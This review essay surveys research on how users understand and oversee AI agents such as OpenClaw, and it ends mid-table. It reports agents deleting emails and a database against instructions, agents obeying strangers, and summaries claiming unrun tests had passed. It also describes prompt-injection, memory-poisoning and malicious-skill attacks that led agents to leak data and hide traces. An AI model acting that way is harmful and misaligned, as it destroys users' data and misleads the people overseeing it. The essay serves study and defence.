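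Participants also underestimated how much authority an agent has after it receives a task. Many began by describing it as an advanced chatbot. Some assumed it would stop and ask before each important step, and realised only during the scenarios that it might carry on by itself. They tended to think of documents and API keys (the passwords that programs use with each other) but forget passwords saved in the browser, scheduled tasks and programs left running in the background.

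Participants decided whether to trust a skill by how popular it was, how well made the tutorial was, and whether the source seemed official. Few said they would regularly read the code, and even the technical participants did so selectively. Popularity is reasonable evidence that a skill works, because people complain about skills that don't. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because a skill can do its job perfectly and also copy the user's files. Some participants knew the names of protective measures such as sandboxes, but one admitted they couldn't explain what a sandbox would protect against.

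Participants rightly doubted that uninstalling the agent would remove everything, because it might have added software, changed settings or stored passwords elsewhere on the computer, and deleting it wouldn't reverse those changes. They therefore wanted a record of its actions after a task, as well as warnings beforehand. Peng and Li designed a prototype called AgentTrace to provide that record.

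Interviews with 16 people can show that a misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is. Peng and Li give counts for only three of their nine findings, so it isn't clear how many of the 16 expected the agent to keep asking for permission. The sample was also young, with nobody over 38. Asking participants about saved passwords may have created some of the unease that the study recorded.

Du (2026) ran a larger survey of 436 OpenClaw users for *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the risk at 3.18 on average and their intention to continue using it at 3.90. Of these users, 53% were under 30 and 59% had a postgraduate degree.

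Du then estimated how strongly these answers were connected. Higher perceived risk went with more distrust (a coefficient of 0.28), and more distrust went with a weaker intention to continue using OpenClaw (−0.22). Multiplying the two gives about −0.06 for the path from risk to intention. A stronger belief that OpenClaw was better than the alternatives went with a better attitude to it (0.32), and a better attitude went with a stronger intention to continue (0.49), which gives about 0.16. On these figures, the path from perceived advantage to intention was about two and a half times as strong as the path from perceived risk.

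A survey taken at a single time can't show that one belief caused another, and people who had already quit OpenClaw because of the risks were less likely to answer. The questions about risk were also very general. In one, respondents rated whether using OpenClaw "involves potential risks", and a person could agree strongly without knowing what a skill is.

### What users wrote on Reddit

Ma and colleagues studied what people wrote about OpenClaw without being asked by a researcher. They collected 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments dated from January 31 to April 26, 2026. A language model picked out those that described the writer's own experience. GPT-5 mini then labelled each one by the main value at stake, such as autonomy, privacy or affordability, and by whether the writer described that value as met. This left 73,093 posts and comments, of which 44,767 also described an outcome.

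| What the post was about | Posts | Value met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Task effectiveness: whether the agent did the job, and how well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Resource burden: money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| The effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk exposure: harm to data or systems, suffered or expected | 1,026 | 10.7% |

A post received the risk label only if it reported harm or clearly expected it, so the low figure in the last row largely follows from how the category was defined. It doesn't mean that OpenClaw failed to protect nine users in ten. The number of posts is more informative. Risk exposure made up 2.3% of the posts with an outcome, and people wrote about task effectiveness 18 times as often.

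Adopters who wrote about risk mostly described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. One was afraid to connect OpenClaw to company data. Another pointed out that the default settings left the agent exposed to outsiders, and listed four protections that an owner should add. This is close to how a security engineer thinks, which suggests that not all ordinary adopters had a crude picture of the risk. Others were giving their agents more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for theirs.

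Some users learned what their agent did unprompted only when they saw the bill. One had been paying a language model provider for 48 automatic checks a day, one every half hour, to see whether anything was scheduled. A bill may not reveal that an agent has quietly copied files to a stranger.

These percentages count posts, not users, and one enthusiastic or angry person may have written dozens. Reddit users who write about a new agent are also unlikely to be typical of the people who later adopt it. In a sample of 400 posts, the model's labels matched the researchers' final decisions between 90% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the label. But the researchers had used the same sample to write their labelling rules, and the reviewers could see the model's labels when deciding. Errors are probably more common in the full set, particularly for rare labels such as risk exposure.

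For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts published between January and July 2026 and kept the 162 that described a concrete security concern, well under 1%. They filtered the posts with two language models and found no mistakes when they checked several hundred rejected posts by hand. Checks of that size could still miss an error rate of half a percent, which would mean they had wrongly rejected about 120 posts, but concrete discussion of security would still be rare.

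The discussions that did take place were often useful. Akhond and colleagues found 543 suggestions for protection in the comments, including limiting the agent's access, isolating it from the rest of the computer, vetting add-ons and requiring human approval. An adopter who found one of these discussions could have learned much of what an engineer would recommend. But most discussion on the same forums was about whether the agent worked and what it cost.

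### Why some accidents become well known

People who don't read about security may still hear about accidents. In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people often judge the likelihood of an event by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. It works well when common events are also the easiest to remember, but misleads people when examples are memorable for other reasons, such as drama or repeated newspaper coverage.

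The social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, describes how the people and organisations that pass on news of a hazard can make it seem larger or smaller than it is. Journalists, officials and friends choose which details to repeat. The public's response can then have effects of its own, such as new rules or lost sales. The framework also covers attenuation, in which a serious hazard receives little attention.

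Suppose an agent has a million users (all numbers here are invented). In one year it deletes the inboxes of 100 users, who all notice and post about it. In the same year, malicious skills copy the files of 1,000 users, but only 10 of them find out and post about it. A reader would see 100 stories about deletion and 10 about theft, although theft was ten times as common. The availability heuristic would then lead the reader to fear deletion more than theft, even if every story was accurate.

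Neither Peng and Li nor Ma and colleagues tested these ideas, so it is only a plausible inference that they shape how people judge agents. Two widely shared accidents show how this could happen.

### The deleted inbox

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that OpenClaw had begun deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete. It had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox, but when she connected her main one, it deleted more than 200 emails.

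The story then spread quickly. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public record of AI incidents. Its entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), is dated the same day and puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026) reported in Fortune, in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, that the post had close to 10 million views by March 5. Speakers had also discussed it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a large technology conference in Barcelona, where the researcher Kate Crawford said that OpenClaw had deleted the "entire inbox" of Meta's head of AI safety. This overstated both the loss and Yue's job. A few days later Krebs on Security (2026), a widely read security news site, retold the story and mentioned screenshots of Yue pleading with the agent to stop.

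Many readers concluded that if this could happen to a specialist, they would have no chance. One commenter quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* decided to stick to "supervised use of AI for now". Supervision is a sensible response to an agent that makes mistakes, provided the person watching can stop it in time.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to trust the agent with her real inbox after testing it on a small one. Ahmed links the failure to the size of the real inbox and to compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep working. An instruction can disappear in the process. "Confirm before acting" was only a sentence in the conversation, and the agent was still able to delete mail. Permission to read mail but not delete it would have prevented the deletions even if the instruction was lost. Someone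 who saw only the headline would have learned that OpenClaw deletes emails, but would have missed this difference between an instruction and a limit on the agent's authority.

### The deleted database

Seven months earlier, a similar story had spread about the company Replit, whose coding agent builds software from written requests. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, had spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that he told the agent to freeze the code and returned to find the database gone. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the incident to July 18, 2025, and adds that the agent reportedly also produced false test results and invented data.

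The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on July 20 that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Three days later, Fortune published *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025), whose headline also included the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure". Much of the coverage focused on what the agent had written about itself. Tom's Hardware, for example, quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

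Lemkin had believed that he couldn't reverse the deletion, and said that he would never trust Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. But Masad said that the company had backups, and Replit recovered the data. It also began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on a development database couldn't damage live data. Readers who followed the story this far could learn to keep backups and give an agent a copy to work on, but those who remembered only the panic and the apology would have learned to fear an unstable machine. They would have resembled the novices in the earlier research who thought a chatbot's nonsense showed that it had a will of its own.

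In both cases the owner soon discovered the damage, knew which agent had caused it and could describe it in a sentence. Neither case involved an attacker. Someone who learned about agents only from these accidents would watch for sudden deletions but see no reason to be careful about skills. Koi Security, a firm whose findings Peng and Li include in their collection, reported 341 malicious OpenClaw skills in early 2026. Another firm, Snyk, reported more than 280 that exposed passwords or personal data. These were large numbers, but there was no single victim to picture.

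The stories also left out lasting changes, such as an altered setting or a planted memory, which can go unnoticed for months, unlike a deleted email. Several people Peng and Li interviewed worried about such changes after thinking through what the agent might do to their own computers. This suggests that a concrete scenario can reveal risks that famous accidents don't.

### What researchers found in the same software

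In February 2026, while the inbox story was spreading, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues were testing OpenClaw agents for a paper called *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents on isolated machines, with email accounts, long-term memory and access to Discord, a group chat service. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them. The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information, took destructive actions, used resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

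In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner told it a secret by email, then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting an email. It eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, asked for confirmation twice, and went ahead. This disabled its email without reliably deleting the secret. The agent stopped to ask before a serious step, as some of Peng and Li's participants expected, but it asked the researcher, when only the owner should have been able to approve the reset.

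The same exercise partly supports people who thought the agent was less independent than its reputation suggested. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely started work on their own and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Getting an agent to check email and reply where appropriate took several days, because at first it kept answering the same messages. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent could be clumsy and dependent in its daily work and still do serious damage when a stranger gave it orders.

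The exercise shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen to an ordinary user. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines and let many people talk to them, against OpenClaw's security advice. A person who runs one agent and keeps strangers off its chat channels avoids some of these dangers, though strangers can still send it email.

Security researchers were also examining OpenClaw's code. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories (notices of weaknesses in a program) filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026.

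| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Carrying out the agent's choice of tool | 69 | 14.7% |
| The sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and other add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| The text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

About half of the advisories concern the gateway and the connections to chat apps, which control who can give the agent orders. Many of these are familiar software defects that have little to do with how capable or well behaved the model is. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the general pattern to a design in which each part of OpenClaw decides separately whom to trust, so moderate weaknesses in different parts could add up to a serious one. Akhond and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from user reports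 and 180 security issues filed with OpenClaw's developers, although they didn't confirm that each reported weakness was exploitable.

These counts show where people looked and what they reported, not where users are most likely to be harmed. Prompt injection, which works through the text the model reads, accounts for only 2.3% of the advisories, probably because advisories mostly record defects that a programmer can fix, and nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely. Skills account for only 6%, but Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that worked through the instructions it gave the model and so bypassed OpenClaw's checks on commands altogether. Tightening the rules on commands would have given users no defence against it.

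*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for the whole system. Its possible attackers include strangers who send messages, people who write web pages and documents, skill developers, people who pass off their own device as the owner's, and other users of a shared agent. An attacker may want to redirect the agent's work, steal data or destroy something. Of these, only destruction resembles what happened in the two famous accidents, neither of which involved an attacker.

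Experts were also still learning what OpenClaw exposed. The 470 advisories appeared at about six a day. Only 73 were out by February 16, so a user who had read them all by then would have known of less than a sixth of the weaknesses that researchers had reported by mid-April. Installing updates promptly would have protected that user from such defects better than understanding the gateway accurately. But users still had to choose which skills to install and which accounts to connect, and in most of the interviews they couldn't say what a skill was.

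## Judging an agent by what it says and what it visibly does

Users who can't explain what a skill is can still watch what the agent does and read what it reports. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The agent worked with invented documents and a test email account.

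The tasks differed in how private the material was, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the student could undo the result. After each task, the students answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average answers to three of them. The last column shows how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
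| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to hand in for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email, which was also by far the task they most wanted to approve. High stakes alone don't explain this, because the students rated the assignment check much like the schedule. In the assignment check, the agent only named a file, which the student could open before handing anything in. But the version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing a draft.

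When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user objects to an act they didn't approve, even though the agent did it competently. They distinguish it from disappointment with a bad result and from the confusion pilots have felt when cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected.

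"Didn't approve" could mislead here, because the task was to draft and send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. People seem to treat asking for an email and approving its exact wording as separate decisions.

Twenty students are enough to show that the same people can want very different amounts of control over the same agent. The difference in how much they wanted to approve its actions was large and consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The study can't show which feature of the email caused the difference. An email can't be unsent, but it also goes to another person, and a bad one could embarrass the sender. The students also rated the email the least successful of the five tasks, so weaker output may explain some of the lost trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email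 second, so the students may have been less surprised by what the agent did later. The researchers expect less technical people to want confirmation at least as much, but they didn't test any.

The agent also did things that were easier to miss. In the schedule task, it saved a file to the student's folder without mentioning it, which 8 of the 20 students said surprised them. Several were uneasy that it had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline. These students could see more than most users can, because the study's screen showed the agent's file operations beside the chat. Even so, they had little wish to approve its actions in either task. This suggests that people react strongly to visible, irreversible acts and have less information to judge by when an agent acts silently.

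### Faults that show and faults that don't

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by giving 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the checks didn't catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

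Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had fixed the fault, so their confidence was almost no help in telling whether the fault remained.

Participants readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail, partly because they had to get the checks to pass before moving on and a comment with the failed checks pointed out the problem. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This drop suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful for only a short time, though the size of the drop is uncertain because only six people did those 11 tasks.

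Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said they paid little attention to an agent's work "unless it is not working". Someone who does this will notice when a program crashes, but not when a hijacked agent still finishes the task they gave it.

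### Plans and displayed reasoning

Users who don't inspect an agent's work directly must rely on its running commentary, which can include a plan at the start, progress messages and displayed reasoning along the way, and a summary at the end. The model generates all of this text, so a tidy plan is mainly evidence that it can write plans well.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how much people trust such plans. In the study, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early and fairly weak model, for six simulated errands. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out step by step. Three of the plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions, and some could do both.

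The results are easiest to interpret for the 63 participants who could do neither, because they all judged the same unedited plans. The trust percentages below are calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Errand | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got it right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange two sums of money | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
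| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book two flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Depending on the plan, 79% to 94% of people trusted it, while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The plan for exchanging money put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. The plan for the Japan trip was sound, so reading it carefully wouldn't have revealed that the agent would usually choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

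He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated only when a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Across the four groups, 75–97% of people met this standard for the sound plans, but only 3–27% did for the flawed ones. The standard is harsh on people who trusted the flawed credit card plan, since the agent usually succeeded with it, and too lenient on those who trusted the plan for Japan. A better reason for concern is that people's trust barely changed with the agent's chance of success.

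Involving people more didn't improve their judgment of the plans. Calibrated trust in the plan averaged 50% or 51% in every group, and participants who could edit the plans made some sound plans worse. Letting people correct the agent's actions as it worked raised the success rate on the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%. Current agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but a rare mistake in an equally tidy plan may be no easier to spot.

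The evidence on displayed reasoning is more mixed. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed them an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong. Each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers split the participants into five equal groups, which saw different amounts of explanation.

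| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's tables show that displayed reasoning reduced false trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, although its text concludes the opposite. This share was 47.3% with no explanation and 41.9% with the full reasoning. People who saw the reasoning accepted more of the right answers and about as many of the wrong ones, which is a modest improvement, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

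The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain the seven-point gap between this group and the one that saw no explanation.

People also judged the AI's answers less accurately when they said its reasoning had helped them understand how it reached them. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said the reasoning hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

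The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented reasoning in six formats to 50 people, with errors planted in some of it. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors better with plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms about sound reasoning, and to high trust combined with little willingness to check. A company that chose the format users preferred could therefore make errors harder to find.

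Palod's and Lim's participants judged answers to set problems, whereas an agent's user often has to follow a long series of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People using the usual display of steps and summaries missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

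So commentary can help people recognise good work, but there is much less evidence that it helps them catch bad work. In several of these studies, it also made people more confident than their accuracy justified.

### What the commentary leaves out

Even a careful reader can't catch a problem that the commentary never mentions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final summaries of coding agents with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions by working developers. The software around the model, not the model itself, records these logs automatically.

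On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This is less bad than it sounds, because the median session had 59 actions, the median summary made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even in an honest summary, four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, and few users would want to read a list of all 59.

It is more worrying that users couldn't have told from the completeness of a summary whether the work would need correcting. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the summary was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

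The summaries also tended to resemble the original plan when the agent had departed from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted plans, actions and claims into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the order of the steps:

drift towards the plan = (summary steps found in order in the plan − summary steps found in order in the log) / steps in the summary

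Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice without running the tests, but its summary says it did all three. All three steps in the summary match the plan and two match the log, so the drift is (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33. Drift was above zero in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions with all the necessary records, and it tended to be greater the further the agent had departed from its plan. The measure is coarse because most summaries contain few claims, and it doesn't show that the models meant to mislead anyone.

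Some summaries were unsupported. One read "All tests pass", but the log showed that the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. A user who remembered a plan to run the tests would have found that summary reassuring.

An agent's summary can mislead by omission even when everything in it is true. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare five contracts, but the agent can open only four. If the summary doesn't mention the fifth, the user may sign the wrong one. A user who relies only on summaries also can't tell whether a problem has become rarer or the agent has stopped mentioning it.

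### Records that the model doesn't write

One remedy is to show users what the agent did, using records that don't depend on the model's own account. AgentTrace, the prototype by Peng and Li, has five linked views for this purpose:

- a timeline of the agent's actions
- a map of the files, passwords, web addresses and other things it touched
- a history of the permissions, tools and accounts it used
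- the likely reason for each action, such as the user's request, a skill or a web page
- a list of changes that remain after the task

The last view would have shown the Virginia Tech students the schedule file that OpenClaw had saved. The view of reasons could help users spot prompt injection by showing that a web page had triggered an action they never requested.

Peng and Li tested the design with 12 people who hadn't taken part in the interviews. The participants examined three prepared scenarios, once with AgentTrace and once with an ordinary chat-style summary and a simplified log. In one scenario an agent got a programming project running, in another it installed a stranger's skill, and in the third it automated a task on the user's computer. Each scenario included risky or lasting changes as well as the requested work.

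| Average result | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for a clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

With the ordinary summary, people often understood that the agent had finished its task but missed what else it had done, such as opening a network connection or leaving a program running. Their cleanup plans were often vague, such as "uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named specific settings, software and scheduled tasks to check.

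AgentTrace improved accuracy as well as confidence, unlike the redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. This may be because the studies set different tasks. Peng and Li asked questions such as whether an agent changed a settings file, which a good record can show directly. The other study asked people to find errors in an agent's answers, and even a complete record of the agent's steps may not show whether an answer is true.

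The evaluation was small and favoured AgentTrace in some ways. The researchers built the scenarios around the same kinds of hidden change that the interface was meant to reveal. AgentTrace was also a mock-up showing prepared data, so the study didn't test whether it could collect a complete record from a working agent. Participants gave higher ratings to their ability to judge how much to trust the agent when they used AgentTrace (5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.3), but the study didn't check whether their trust matched the agent's actual safety.

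Participants also examined the records because the researchers asked them to. At home, a user would have to open AgentTrace after a task that seemed to have gone well, which is when Dissanayake's participants tended to stop checking.

Users also see a record only after the agent has acted. A student could delete the unwanted schedule file after learning about it, but nobody could take back the email to the professor. When Pochampally and colleagues asked the students what protections they wanted, 15 of the 20 chose better previews before the agent acts, and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

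## An experiment in which compromised agents deceived 303 people

A preview helps only if the reader can recognise bad work. An experiment published in February 2026 tested whether people can do this when someone has tampered with the agent. The researchers recruited 303 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half used AI every day, 39% worked in technical jobs, and 89% had at least a bachelor's degree.

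Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, playing a role such as a project manager choosing whom to hire. They worked with simulated inboxes and documents, and with agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers had set up every agent to go wrong.

| Task | What the compromised agent did |
| --- | --- |
| Write cover letters | Put an oddity into a letter |
| Pick the best job candidate | Favoured one candidate unfairly |
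| Report on a patient's questionnaire | Exaggerated the patient's risk |
| Assess a programmer's code | Reached a flawed verdict |
| Answer a question from web sources | Stopped searching and invented its sources |
| Recommend a software package | Recommended a malicious one |
| Book a medical appointment, then a flight | Put health details in the flight booking |
| Answer email | Sent personal data to a stranger and deleted the traces |
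| Compare two ride services | Overstated one service's price |

The first five tasks used prompt injection. In the other four, the researchers corrupted the agent's memory, its stored information, or one of its tools. When they tested all nine setups beforehand, the GPT-4o agents misbehaved as intended 98.9% of the time.

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. "Yes" and "unsure" both counted as noticing. People who gave either answer then described the problem, and the researchers checked whether they had identified the attack.

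### What people expected and what they noticed

Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants said they trusted AI systems to do tasks accurately, 75.9% said they often checked AI output, and 75.3% felt able to spot problems. The trust figure includes people who answered "moderately", the middle of five options. Counting "moderately" answers in the same way would raise the share who felt able to spot problems to 96.4%.

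Participants who saw only a basic warning noticed something 8.6% of the time and correctly identified the attack 2.7% of the time. The researchers present these as percentages of people, but they must be percentages of tasks. The results table puts 183 people in this group, and no whole number of them makes 8.6%. The group did 549 tasks in total, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%.

The difference matters because each person had three chances to notice something. The 47 tasks could have come from as few as 16 people or as many as 47, which is between 9% and 26% of the group. Across the whole experiment, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once. That is better than 8.6% suggests, but most participants still went through three compromised tasks without noticing anything.

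People's opinions of their own alertness were no guide to how they did. Those who felt confident of spotting problems noticed something in 8.0% of tasks, compared with 8.9% for everyone else. Those who said they often checked AI output did no better than those who checked less. (These comparisons count 75 noticed tasks in total, whereas the results for the different warnings imply 128. Leaving out the "unsure" answers might explain the gap.)

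People who reported little trust in the agent during a task noticed something wrong 23% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest. The researchers treat this as evidence that scepticism protects people. But participants rated their trust after finishing the task, so some may have trusted the agent less because they had already noticed something wrong.

### Three kinds of warning

Some participants saw a single notice at the start, like the cookie banner on a website. Others saw a small icon and warning beside every reply. The rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing.

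| Warning | People, according to the results table | Tasks in which they noticed something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One notice at the start | 183 | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 60 | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts | 60 | 25.0% |

Correct identification also rose, from 2.7% with the opening notice to 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of the people given the notice recalled seeing it.

The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. The description of the method gives three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, formed at random, but the results table gives 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but the reported percentages fit only the second. For example, 103 people would have done 309 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 309 gives a percentage that rounds to 20.0%.

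Random assignment with equal chances would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one group. The researchers may have used unequal chances, which would not be a problem. Or they may have formed the groups in some other way, such as recruiting them at different times, in which case the groups could have differed in more than the warning they saw.

If the groups were comparable, the constant reminder and the interrupting alert both beat the opening notice by too much to attribute to chance. But chance could explain the difference between the reminder and the alert. Participants noticed the deception in 36 of 180 tasks with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt opening notices, but little reason to prefer interrupting alerts to constant reminders.

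Every task also contained an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often the same people would have reported something unusual when the agent was not compromised. An alert that the output looks suspicious might by itself prompt a "yes", but correct identification also rose, which suggests that the alert did more than that. Even so, people who had just received an alert reported nothing unusual in three tasks out of four.

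The alert helped most where participants could easily check the agent's work by looking at the letter or the sources. The share who noticed the deception rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search. It rose less for email, from 9.3% to 15%, and for the ride comparison, from 7.9% to 15%. The 60 people who saw the alert were divided among three sets of tasks, so each percentage with the alert is based on about 20 people, and 15% is three people.

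### Where attention went

The researchers sorted people's explanations of what they had missed into six patterns, and emphasized absorption in the task most. A person deciding which candidate to hire reads the agent's ranking as an answer to that question, and has little attention left to consider whether someone has interfered with the agent.

Some participants checked the first few results, found them correct and trusted the rest. Others found the agent so useful that they put up with the security risk. Some assumed that an agent that performed well must also be safe, and some grew less careful as good results accumulated. Others took a security warning as a reason to trust the system more.

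The experiment may have encouraged some of the participants' absorption in their tasks. An introductory video told them to work in a natural, task-oriented way, so that they wouldn't guess what the researchers were studying. The patterns also come from participants' comments, which can show that a habit exists but not how common it is or how much harm it does.

Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described similar habits in ordinary use. One examined the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others checked carefully only when the work was important, which is sensible if checking takes time. But one said that, when busy, they might not realise they had stopped thinking about the output. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

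An agent's method can also reassure people when its answer is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A compromised agent can follow a reasonable process too, because an attacker who plants a false fact doesn't need to change the agent's later steps.

### When a warning sounds like honesty

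Some participants took the warnings as evidence that somebody was looking after security, although the warnings were meant to make them check. Many of those who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack said afterwards that their trust in AI agents had risen. One explained that the alerts had made them feel safer.

This reaction makes some sense when the same reminder appears beside every reply, because it doesn't identify which reply is bad and shows only that the company thinks about risk. An alert about one suspicious result ought to be different, but people who missed the attack despite an alert rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed. User satisfaction could therefore mislead a company about whether its alerts work.

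*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a similar reaction from a survey of 52 people who rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. One respondent said a disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Moving the disclaimer or making it bolder had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. That result is weak evidence, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who had seen one. It is plausible that warnings can reassure people, but the evidence is mainly a few people's comments.

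### What a bad experience changes

The experiment also compared people who had encountered AI problems before with people who had not. All three answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Had heard of or experienced problems (193 people) | Had not, or were unsure (110 people) |
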